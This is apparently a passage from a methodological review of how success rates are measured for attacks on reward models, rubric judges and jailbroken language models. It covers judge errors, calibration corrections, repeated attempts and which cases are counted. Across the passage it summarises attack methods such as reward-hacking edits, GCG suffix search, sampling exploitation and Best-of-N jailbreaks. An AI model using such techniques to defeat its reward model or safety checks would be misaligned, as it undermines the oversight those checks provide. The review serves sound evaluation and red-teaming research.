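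Pathmanathan and Huang therefore had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the new responses. They defined "appropriateness" as how close this rating is to the original response's rating. They calculated it separately from the success rate, which counts every reversal, even if the response changed class. If 80 percent of responses kept their class and 60 percent reversed the ranking, the share that did both could be from 40 to 60 percent. The criterion requires both, so researchers should count only the responses that did both.

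Mistakes in the dataset also carry over into the labels. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants help with a cyberattack on a financial institution, and both the chosen and the rejected response provide it. REFORM's new "preferred" response is a garbled refusal, which the target scores at −1.21, while it scores the rejected response at 2.08. This is a real failure of the target, since even a badly written refusal is better than help with a crime. Yet the refusal would score poorly on appropriateness, because its harmfulness differs greatly from that of the original chosen response.

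Some reversals would occur even without a new response. The original reward model ranked only 63.3 percent of ordinary test pairs correctly on the Anthropic preference data and 68.8 percent on BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Putting the dataset's own chosen response through the same test would therefore give a success rate of about 37 percent on the Anthropic data and 31 percent on BeaverTails. Pathmanathan and Huang largely avoid this problem when they select pairs for retraining, by using the 5 percent that the target ranks correctly with the most confidence.

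### ARES: checking the judge on a sample

*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) searches for harmful requests that defeat both a language model and its reward model. A third model writes each request, along with one harmful and one safe response to test the reward model directly. An automatic judge rates the language model's own response from 0 (a complete refusal) to 5 (extremely harmful), and any score above 0 counts as unsafe.

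The judge, the language model under attack and the reward model are all Qwen models or built on them, so shared weaknesses are a serious concern. Liang and colleagues gave 100 randomly chosen responses from the attack's output to three security researchers and to DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from another developer.

| Second opinion | Agreement on responses judged safe | Agreement on responses judged unsafe |
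|---|---|---|
| Three security researchers | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98% | 97% |

Sampling from the attack's output is the right choice, because agreement on ordinary responses is weak evidence of agreement on responses selected by an attack. The sample also provides the error rates needed to correct the success rate statistically. But 100 responses is a small sample. If half were judged safe and no errors were found among those 50, the true error rate for responses judged safe could still be almost 6 percent.

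The check covers only part of the attack. It supports the distinction between refusing a harmful request and engaging with it at all, which is easier to judge than how harmful a response is or which of two responses is better. It also covers only the language model's own responses. The ready-made harmful and safe responses still depend on labels fixed by construction, although there is little doubt about those labels when a safe refusal is paired with detailed harmful instructions.

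### RubricArmor: confirming a stated defect

Yang and colleagues give their judge a narrower task. The attacking model must submit both a response and a description of what is wrong with it. If the response earns the full reward, the judge decides whether the described defect is real and whether it substantially harms the response. The judge never sees the rubric or the scores, so the high reward cannot influence it. Its instructions require concrete evidence and an answer of "false" unless both points are established.

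Naming the defect should reduce the kind of oversight that may have affected Llama 405B, since a judge told about gibberish in the fourth paragraph can check that paragraph. It can also make false successes more likely, because the judge reads an argument against the response and none in its favour. The attacker and the judge run on the same underlying model, by default Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. If that model is wrong about a fact, the attacker may report a correct statement as an error and the judge may agree. Such a shared weakness would inflate the success rate, whereas one shared by the judge and the target lowers it. Using a different model as the judge would be a simple improvement, because the current judge is likely to repeat the attacker's factual errors even though it sees separate input.

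Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors can carry over into the repaired rubrics, but they have indirect evidence that most confirmed defects are real. Rubrics revised to catch these defects ranked 77.1 percent of labelled response pairs correctly, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1 percent for the original rubrics. The figure was 71.7 percent in a variant where the attacker described possible defects without writing a response and no judge confirmed them. The 7-point gain from confirmed defects would be unlikely if most of them were imaginary. But the variant removed both the response and the confirmation, so it does not show how much the judge contributed, and an average over test sets does not show which individual attacks succeeded. A human check of a random sample of confirmed defects, like the one in ARES, would directly measure what share of them are real.

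## How do errors in the labels change the measured success rate?

An attack success rate is the share of attempts judged successful, and both people and automatic judges get some verdicts wrong. Researchers can estimate the true rate if they know how often a judge misses real successes and how often it counts failures as successes. They measure these error rates by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels, so the estimate also depends on how reliable those labels are.

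### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 attacks as successes or failures. Their raw agreement is the share of attacks to which they give the same label. Some agreement would occur even if each annotator handed out labels at random in their usual proportions. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The table shows two invented cases in which the annotators disagree equally often in each direction.

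| | Both label success | Both label failure | Disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack that works half the time | 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| Attack that nearly always works | 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

In the second case, each annotator labels 90 percent of the attacks as successes, so chance agreement is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Agreement can exceed chance by at most 18 percentage points, so the same ten disagreements lower the chance-corrected agreement much more.

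*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* gives an example of this. Four language models labelled 1,139 answers for faithfulness to the source, correctness and completeness. The study measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters by averaging agreement over all pairs. On faithfulness, 86 percent of the answers fell into one category. Raw agreement was 84.3 percent and chance agreement was 74.7 percent, so kappa was only 0.379. With two equally common labels, the same raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.69.

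The dominant label is only part of the explanation, however, because the models did disagree more about faithfulness than about correctness. Chance agreement on correctness was also 74.7 percent, but raw agreement was 94.2 percent and kappa was 0.771. Most of the models' disagreements had little effect on which answer in a pair ranked higher. When the researchers rebuilt 1,220 preference pairs from the other models' labels, 91.7 percent kept their direction and only 1.2 percent reversed.

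Kappa is a poor summary for very successful attacks. If two annotators label every attack a success, chance agreement is 100 percent and the formula becomes 0/0. Reporting agreement separately for successes and failures is more useful, and ARES (Liang et al.) does this for safe and unsafe responses. In the second row of the table, when one annotator labels an attack a success, the other agrees 94 percent of the time, but when one labels it a failure, the other agrees only half the time.

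### Unstable choices and differences of taste

Two annotators may disagree because one of them chose carelessly, or because they want different things from an answer. Asking the same person twice helps to separate these explanations. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had participants repeat comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response again in 34 of 46 comparisons (73.9 percent) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (58.6 percent) where they had called it "slightly better". With samples this small, the 95 percent interval extends about 22 points either side of the 15-point gap, so the test is weak evidence that strong preferences are more stable.

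A simple model converts these figures to error rates. Suppose each participant has a fixed preference and independently expresses it correctly with probability a each time. The two choices then match with probability a² + (1 − a)². The overall match rate of 68 percent implies that a is 0.80, so one choice in five would be wrong. For the slight preferences, a would be about 0.71. Participants in this study compared two competent answers to their own questions, so errors are probably less common when one answer has an obvious flaw, such as gibberish.

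Much of the disagreement between annotators isn't error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined two public datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. By this definition, 39 percent of the pairs in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2 were diverging. Agreement was low. Weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

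The researchers then looked for the causes in a sample of diverging pairs, allowing more than one cause per pair. Length was a cause in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts or garbled text, were a cause in only 14 and 24 percent, respectively. Other common causes were formatting and prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation.

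Adding annotators can correct careless labels, but it won't produce a single right answer where tastes differ. If an attack makes responses longer or adds headings, its true success rate depends on whose preferences count. Researchers could report the share of annotators who prefer the ordinary response, or calculate the success rate only on pairs where nearly all annotators agree.

Automatic judges and reward models tend to hide such disagreement. On MultiPref, a language model judge picked a winner in 73.8 percent of the diverging pairs and 73.1 percent of the pairs where people largely agreed. Llama-Nemotron 70B, the gold model in the Adv-RM simulations, matched 63.8 percent of individual human preferences on MultiPref. No model could match all of them, because the annotators contradicted one another, but a gold model's ranking can correspond only loosely to any one person's.

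### Ties and the chance level

Reported agreement depends heavily on whether researchers count ties. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of automatic judges, had GPT-4 and 58 human experts compare six models' answers to 80 questions. It calculated agreement both with ties as a third possible verdict and without them. It counted GPT-4's verdict as a tie if the verdict changed with the order of the answers. The table gives the results for the first turn of the conversations.

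| | Random verdicts | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties included | 33% | 66% | 63% |
| Ties excluded | 50% | 85% | 81% |

Excluding ties raises the experts' agreement from 63 to 81 percent without making them more reliable. Part of the increase comes from chance, because random verdicts match more often when there are two options instead of three. After correcting for chance with the kappa formula, agreement still rises from about 0.45 to 0.62. This remaining increase arises because excluding ties removes about a third of the comparisons, including many of the closest ones. An agreement of 85 percent without ties is therefore weak evidence that a judge is reliable on subtle edits, where ties are common.

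GPT-4's agreement with people also rose from 70 percent to nearly 100 percent as the gap between the two models being compared widened. A judge that does well on pairs with an obvious winner may do much worse when the winner is less clear.

The human labels could also change. When an expert's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's judgment. The experts found that judgment reasonable in 75 percent of these cases and were willing to change their choice in 34 percent. Some had presumably missed something, and others may just have been open to persuasion.

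### From judge errors to a measured rate

An automatic judge's sensitivity is the share of true successes that it labels correctly, and its specificity is the share of true failures that it labels correctly. The successes it reports are a mixture of true successes that it recognizes and failures that it mistakes for successes:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

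Suppose 50 of 100 attacks truly succeed, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. It correctly labels 45 of the 50 successes and wrongly labels 15 of the 50 failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 60 percent.

Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show that a judge can be equally accurate on two equally vulnerable systems and still make them look different. In their example, both systems have a true attack success rate of 50 percent and the judge labels 80 percent of each system's responses correctly, but the measured rates are 60 and 46 percent. The table gives the error rates that these figures imply.

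| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 0.90 | 0.70 | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| The other system | 0.76 | 0.84 | 80% | 50% | 46% |

The 14-point gap arises because the judge mostly errs by labeling failures as successes on the first system, but more often labels successes as failures on the second. Reporting only the judge's accuracy would hide this difference.

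Whether the measured rate is too high or too low also depends on the true rate. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, the expected measured rate is too high when the true rate is below 75 percent and too low when it is above. It always lies between 30 and 90 percent. Two attacks with true rates of 20 and 80 percent would have expected measured rates of 42 and 78 percent, so the gap between them would shrink from 60 points to 36. If the error rates are the same for both attacks, the better attack still has the higher measured rate on average, provided that sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.

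### Working back to the true rate

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for automatic judges. They estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

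Suppose an attack has a measured success rate of 24 percent, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.30 and a specificity of 0.99. The estimated true rate is (0.24 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.30 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.23 / 0.29, or about 79 percent. For Adv-RM on Llama-Nemotron 70B, the measured success rate was also 24 percent when Llama 405B judged the attacks, but 83 percent when people did. The error rates in this example are invented, so the similar result proves nothing about that experiment, but low sensitivity could account for a gap of that size.

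The answer is very sensitive to the assumed error rates.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 96% |
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 79% |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 76% |
| 0.35 | 0.99 | 68% |

If researchers had estimated the sensitivity of 0.30 from 50 true successes, its 95 percent interval would run from about 0.19 to 0.44, and the estimated true rate could be anything from 54 to 100 percent. Even if they knew both error rates exactly, measuring the rate on 128 pairs would leave an uncertainty of about 26 percentage points either way, because the correction divides the sampling error by 0.29.

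Sensitivity and specificity must add up to more than 1 for the correction to make sense. A judge that always picks the response shown first never reports a success under the both-orders rule, so its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1. The correction's denominator is then zero, and no calculation can recover the true rate from the judge's verdicts.

Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the measured rate and the two error rates. In one of their examples, about 200 calibration labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, given unlimited verdicts from the judge. This example is favourable because the measured rate of 30 percent equals the judge's rate of false successes, so the estimated true rate is zero and the lower half of the interval is cut off. With the same judge and a measured rate of 50 percent, an interval that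 narrow would need about 880 labels under their variance formula.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the average error of the judge without estimating sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference, researchers have the judge label a large number of attacks, and have both the judge and people label a smaller random sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimate as:

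estimated true rate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − human rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose a judge labels 24 percent of 1,000 attacks as successes. In a separate sample of 100 attacks, people find 78 successes, and the judge finds 23 of those and no others. The corrected estimate of the success rate is 24 − (23 − 78) = 79 percent, where the part in brackets is the judge's average error in percentage points.

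The confidence interval comes from adding the variance of the judge's rate on the large set to the variance of the average error in the labelled sample. Here the judge and the annotators disagree on 55 of the 100 attacks, so the average error is uncertain and the interval extends about 10 points on either side of the estimate. The next table compares this method with the others and adds a second invented judge that makes only 5 errors in 100 on an attack that succeeds half the time.

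| Method | Judge that misses most successes | Judge with 5 errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 78% ± 8 | 50% ± 10 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 79% ± 10 | 50% ± 5 |
| Inverted formula | 81% ± 29 | 50% ± 6 |

Adding the better judge's verdicts to the human labels makes the interval about half as wide as with human labels alone, but adding the poor judge's verdicts makes the estimate worse. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the inverted formula. They also describe a tuned version that gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. With the poor judge, the tuned version would do only slightly better than human labels alone.

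Poor judges of this sort may be common. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight language models judge one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Calibrating the judge for the inverted formula took fewer human labels than measuring the model's accuracy directly in only 6 of the 56 pairings of judge and model, even though the comparison ignored the cost of the judge's verdicts. On a benchmark with images, using a judge did not reduce the number of labels needed in any pairing.

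A judge can be accurate and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, its verdicts were 84 percent accurate, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. A judge that accepted every answer would have been about 81 percent accurate, because GPT-5.5 was right on about that share of the questions. Similarly, if an attack nearly always works, a judge could score well by calling every attempt a success.

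### Error rates that differ between attacks

Both corrections assume that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the calibration sample as on the attacks being measured. Suppose one attack hides gibberish in a long response and another repeats the prompt, and each truly succeeds 80 percent of the time. The judge's specificity is 0.99 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.30 for the hidden gibberish and 0.99 for the repeated prompt. The measured success rates are therefore about 24 and 79 percent.

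If researchers calibrate the judge on repeated prompts and apply the result to the gibberish, the corrected rate is still 24 percent. The error remains, but the number looks more trustworthy. Doing the reverse gives a corrected rate of 270 percent, which is obviously wrong. Prediction-powered inference fails too, since the average error on one attack would be the wrong amount to subtract for the other.

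Differences like this occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that common jailbreak judges wrongly count some invented or irrelevant output as a success. They suggest that attacks using strings of nonsense characters may cause more of this output, and so receive inflated success rates. In another study they cite, the judge marked responses containing only placeholder tokens as harmful, and the researchers had to filter these out. Attacks on reward models also often produce strange text, and a judge may make different mistakes on different kinds of text.

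*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared calibration can give badly wrong results. The study compares the accuracy of two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The table shows the conclusions researchers would have drawn with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
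|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inverted formula, one calibration for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inverted formula, separate calibrations | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate calibrations | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw verdicts already favoured the wrong model by 12.7 points. A shared calibration divides that difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by 0.38 nearly tripled the wrong model's lead, to 33 points. Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the judge was so poor on Gemma's answers that inverting the formula gave an interval too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference favoured the right model but overstated its lead. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, a shared calibration again favoured the wrong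 model, by 21.8 points.

Fiedler recommends calculating the judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 separately for each model being compared and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. Comparing attacks this way requires a separate calibration sample for each attack. When attacks are nearly tied, sharing one calibration can mislead even if the judge's quality differs little between them. On mathematics questions, the two models differed by only 0.3 points and the intervals for the difference in judge quality included zero, but a shared calibration still led to the confident conclusion that Gemma was worse.

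Lee and colleagues point out that prediction-powered inference can fail if the true success rate in the labelled sample differs from that in the large set, even when the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.90, the specificity is 0.70, and the true rate in the large set is 50 percent, which gives a measured rate of 60 percent. If only 25 percent of the labelled sample are successes, the measured rate there is 45 percent, which is 20 points too high. Prediction-powered inference subtracts those 20 points from 60 and gives 40 percent, while the inverted formula still gives the correct 50 percent. Labelling a random sample of the attack's own output avoids this problem for both methods.

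### Errors in the human labels

These corrections treat the human labels as correct. If the labels are wrong, a larger calibration set makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the resulting error.

Suppose an attack truly succeeds 95 percent of the time and annotators label each case correctly with probability 0.80, the figure implied by the repeat test above. They would report success in 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 77 percent of cases. A perfect automatic judge would report 95 percent. Measured against the human labels, its sensitivity would be 0.99 but its specificity only 0.17, because most of the attacks that annotators called failures were really successes. The inverted formula and prediction-powered inference would both change the judge's correct 95 percent to 77 percent.

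Using several annotators per case can reduce this error. If each is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right 90 percent of the time and the majority of five 94 percent. Their mistakes won't be independent if everyone skims a long response and misses the same gibberish. In that case, it is better to give annotators more time, or to tell them which defect is suspected, as in RubricArmor.

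### Choosing the calibration sample

The calibration set must be a random sample of outputs from the attack under test, labelled by people who do not know the judge's verdicts. It must include outputs that the judge labelled as failures. Checking only the reported successes would show how many of them are false, but it would miss the successes that the judge wrongly labelled as failures, which make up most of the errors when the judge has low sensitivity.

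The Adv-RM experiment came close to this design, with 50 human verdicts for each attack on each target. If those pairs were among the 128 that the automatic judges ranked, publishing the human and automatic verdicts for each pair would let readers roughly estimate each judge's sensitivity. On Llama-Nemotron 70B, the annotators judged about 40 of the 50 to be successes, which leaves only about ten failures for estimating specificity.

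## How do the number of attempts and the choice of cases change the success rate?

Even with a perfect judge, the success rate depends on how many attempts an attack gets on each prompt and which prompts researchers count. An attack that fails 99 times out of 100 will usually succeed at least once in a few hundred tries. The rate also rises when researchers leave out cases where the attack did badly.

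### At least one success in n attempts

Suppose each attempt on a prompt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The remaining probability is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 4.9% | 32% |
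| 1% | 1% | 3.9% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a jailbreaking study that Chouldechova and colleagues criticize. It compared Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings for sampling text, with GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the study reported success rates of 89 percent for Generation Exploitation and 31 percent for GCG. Generation Exploitation produced 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. GCG produced only one response to each request, using the string from the last of its 500 search steps. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the strings from 392 of those steps.

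The formula gives the success rate for a whole set of prompts only if p is the same for all of them. The next table shows three invented attacks that each succeed in 20 percent of single attempts.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% on every prompt | 20% | 59% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| Varies widely between prompts | 20% | 36% | 46% | 61% |
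| 100% on a fifth of prompts, 0% on the rest | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The middle row draws each prompt's chance of success from a beta distribution with parameters 0.2 and 0.8. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this kind of model, which treats each prompt's chance as unknown. Putting the average chance into the simple formula gives an upper limit on the success rate, and the true rate may be far lower.

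Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under many sampling settings. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20 percent except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success began to rise at much less random settings, because added randomness left fewer requests with almost no chance of success.

The same uncertainty affects the result of Tamber and colleagues, who inserted at least 100 different sentences into each response and raised the target's score in 2.33 percent of tries. This average doesn't show how the successes were distributed among the responses. If every try had the same chance of success, about 90 percent of responses would have had at least one success in 100 tries. If a few responses were vulnerable to every sentence and the rest to none, only 2.33 percent of responses would have had a success.

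### The resampling baseline

An attack that gets many attempts should be compared with an equal number of attempts without it. One study of 17 jailbreaks gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request, but its baseline used only one response to each unaltered request. For Llama 2 7B Chat, that baseline was 31 percent. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unaltered request at a very random setting, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. The original study reported a success rate of 88 percent, give or take 4 points, for its best jailbreak and below 60 percent for most of the others. The 5-point gap is only approximate because the two studies used different judges, but most of the best jailbreak's apparent advantage over the baseline could have come from repeated attempts.

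For an attack on a reward model, the equivalent baseline is a set of ordinary responses from the baseline policy, with as many per prompt as the attack has candidates. This baseline matters even under the strict criterion. If the correlation between the two scorers is 0.5, a single ordinary response meets that criterion by chance 0.23 percent of the time, and at least one of 50 would meet it up to 11 percent of the time.

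Rare random errors also add up over many queries. In *JevAdvBench*, whose targets return decisions instead of text, sending an unchanged question again turned a correct decision into a wrong one 0.17 percent of the time. Several of the benchmark's attacks are allowed up to 96 queries per question. At that error rate, 96 unchanged queries would produce at least one wrong decision on up to 15 percent of questions. The benchmark's search reduces this risk by continuing until the decision is wrong by a set margin or it has used all its queries.

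### Keeping the best candidate

Many attacks generate several candidates but check only one against the ground truth. For each test prompt, Bukharin and colleagues generated four Adv-RM responses and kept the one on which the two reward models disagreed most. For TextFooler, they kept the candidate that raised the target score most, out of 50 according to the paper's main text or 100 according to its appendix. The success rate can't exceed the share of prompts with at least one successful candidate, and it will be lower if the selection often picks a failed candidate when a successful one was available.

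Choosing the highest-scoring candidate also favours errors. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, a mathematical model of decisions by fallible judges, points out that when candidates are equally good, the one with the largest error in its favour scores highest. If errors are normally distributed, the winner is overrated by an average of 1.03 standard deviations with four candidates, 2.25 with 50 and 2.51 with 100. Because the increase from 50 to 100 is small, the uncertainty about TextFooler's number of candidates makes little difference here.

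The effect on chance reversals depends on how the attack selects its candidate. The table shows how often the selected candidate would meet the standard criterion by chance. It extends the earlier model of chance reversals, where r is the correlation between the target's and the ground truth's score differences, and assumes that the candidates are independent.

| Candidate selected | r | One candidate | Best of 4 | Best of 50 |
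|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lead in the target's score | 0 | 25% | 47% | 50% |
| Largest lead in the target's score | 0.5 | 17% | 26% | 10% |
| Largest gap between target and ground truth | 0 | 25% | 61% | 96% |
| Largest gap between target and ground truth | 0.5 | 17% | 42% | 79% |

When r is zero, picking the candidate that the target scores highest makes the target prefer it, but the ground truth is still equally likely to prefer either response. When r is 0.5, a very large lead in the target's score usually means that the response really is better, and picking the best of 50 candidates produces fewer reversals than using a single candidate. Picking the candidate with the largest gap between the two scorers is much riskier, because a reversal is itself a disagreement between them, and with enough candidates this rule will nearly always find one.

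Even after this selection, chance could still explain TextFooler's 18.8 percent success rate under the standard criterion for some values of r between 0 and 0.5. Adv-RM's selection is closer to the riskier rule because its second reward model learned from the gold model's labels. But even if the target and gold scores were independent, at least one of four ordinary responses would meet the strict criterion only 4.9 percent of the time, far below Adv-RM's 100 percent.

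### Search budgets

The swap attacks of Tamber and colleagues improve a response step by step. At each step, the target scores 256 altered versions, and the attack keeps the best 16 as starting points for the next step. With up to 512 steps, the target may score about 131,000 versions of one response. These attempts are not independent, so the formula above does not apply, and researchers have to measure directly how the number of attempts affects the success rate.

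Tamber and colleagues did this for retrievers, models that score how relevant a passage is to a search query. They used simple edits to characters and words, and compared the full search with one that had a sixteenth of the budget.

| Retriever | Small search | Full search |
|---|---|---|
| No training against attacks | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained against these edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

With the small search, training appears to have nearly solved the problem, but the full search still defeats the trained model in most cases. The comparison did not include reward models, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

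When an attack is allowed a very large number of attempts, its success rate can stay high even if the attack has become harder. Word swaps proposed by a language model succeeded on 99.3 percent of rejected responses with an ordinary reward model, and on 97.0 percent after combined training against several attacks. The training made the attack harder, since the average number of steps rose from 49 to 83.

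These averages count each failure as 512 steps, so they depend on where the search stops. For the simple character and word edits, the same training raised the average from 98 to 276 steps, mostly because failures became more common. Without the failures, the average rose from about 68 to about 136 steps.

A curve of success rate against budget would show both how quickly an attack succeeds and its final success rate. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) recommends such curves for jailbreaks, with the budget measured in calls to the target model. It compared two attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: TAP, which uses a language model to refine its requests, and Best-of-N, which tries random variations. TAP's success rate was higher after five calls (60.5 versus 43.5 percent), but Best-of-N's was higher after 100 calls (96.0 versus 91.5 percent).

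In *JevAdvBench*, the first proposed edit succeeded 13.1 percent of the time and the full search succeeded 43.2 percent of the time, on a sample of 465 combinations of question and attack method. The search budget ranged from 64 to 1,024 queries depending on the method, so differences in success rate between methods partly reflect their budgets.

The number of candidates at test time can greatly understate the effort behind an attack that has to be trained. Adv-RM needs only four responses per test prompt, but training its attacking policy took about 12 hours on 16 GPUs, with both reward models scoring its responses throughout. TextFooler needs no such training. A fair account would report how many of the target's scores were used in training separately from how many were used at test time, since an attacker trains once and can then attack any number of prompts.

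### Which cases count

Suppose an attack runs on 200 prompts. The target ranks the original pair correctly on 160 of them, and the attack produces a response that passes its filter on 100 of those 160. Of these 100 responses, 80 succeed. The success rate is 40 percent over all prompts, 50 percent over the correctly ranked pairs, and 80 percent over the responses that passed the filter.

The success rate over all prompts measures how often a user can expect the attack to work. The rate over only the pairs that the target ranked correctly before the attack measures the damage done by the attack, because it excludes mistakes the target was already making. The rate after filtering measures how reliable the surviving attacks are. It is the relevant rate for researchers who want to add those attacks to a reward model's training data, but it leaves out every prompt on which the attack produced nothing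 usable.

Counting only correctly ranked pairs can make a poor reward model look robust. Suppose there are 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and an attack reverses 20 percent of the correctly ranked easy pairs and 70 percent of the correctly ranked hard ones.

| | Correct before the attack | Reversed | Success rate | Wrong after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reward model | 60 easy, 40 hard | 12 easy, 28 hard | 40% | 40 of 100 |
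| Weak reward model | 60 easy, 0 hard | 12 easy | 20% | 52 of 100 |

The attack success rate is half as high on the weak model as on the stronger one, but the weak model makes more errors after the attack. The two measures disagree because the success rate excludes the hard pairs that the weak model had already judged wrongly before the attack.

Tamber and colleagues avoid this by testing every reward model on the same 100 prompts, which every model in the study ranked correctly before the attack. In the example, both models would be tested on easy pairs and have a success rate of 20 percent. But if one weak model ranks hard prompts incorrectly, those prompts are excluded for every model, so success rates from studies with different sets of models are not directly comparable.

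Reviews that discard invalid edits also change the denominator, and they affect some methods much more than others. *JevAdvBench* kept 93 percent of its sentence paraphrases but only 19 percent of the attacks that add a nearly correct option, which left 67 cases. Discarding invalid edits is reasonable when measuring the target's weaknesses, but a measure of the attack's efficiency should count them as failures, because the attacker used queries on them.

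Readers cannot always tell the denominator from a published percentage. Bukharin and colleagues report a strict success rate of 92.91 percent on 128 training prompts. But 118 successes out of 128 would be 92.2 percent and 119 would be 93.0, so the rate must average several responses per prompt or use another total. They also describe 50 human-labelled samples per method, but one of the human success rates is 23.64 percent, which is impossible with 50 verdicts and would fit 13 out of 55. These discrepancies are too small to affect the conclusions, but publishing the counts would have resolved them.

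### Intervals for small samples

The usual standard error of a success rate is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of cases, so it was zero for the Adv-RM attacks that succeeded every time. For small samples, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. In its simulations with 100 cases, 95 percent intervals from the usual formula contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes.

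The 95 percent Wilson interval contains every true rate p that satisfies:

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error on the right uses the possible true rate p instead of the observed rate p̂, so it does not fall to zero when every trial succeeds. For 50 successes in 50 trials, p̂ is 1 and the inequality becomes 1 − p ≤ 1.96√(p(1 − p)/50). Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − p gives 1 − p ≤ 0.0768p, so p is at least 1/1.0768, or 92.9 percent.

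| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50 of 50 | 100% to 100% | 92.9% to 100% |
| 10 of 50 | 8.9% to 31.1% | 11.2% to 33.0% |
| 24 of 128 | 12.0% to 25.5% | 12.9% to 26.4% |
| 0 of 128 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 2.9% |

These intervals assume independent cases. In the tests by Tamber and colleagues, each of the three rejected responses to a prompt has to outscore the same chosen response. If that chosen response has an unusually low score, all three attacks become easier. With combined training, the character and word edits succeeded on 62.7 percent of the 300 responses. Treating the responses as independent gives a margin of about 5.5 points either way. If the three outcomes for each prompt were always identical, there would be only 100 independent cases, and the margin would be 9.5 points. The true margin is probably between the two.

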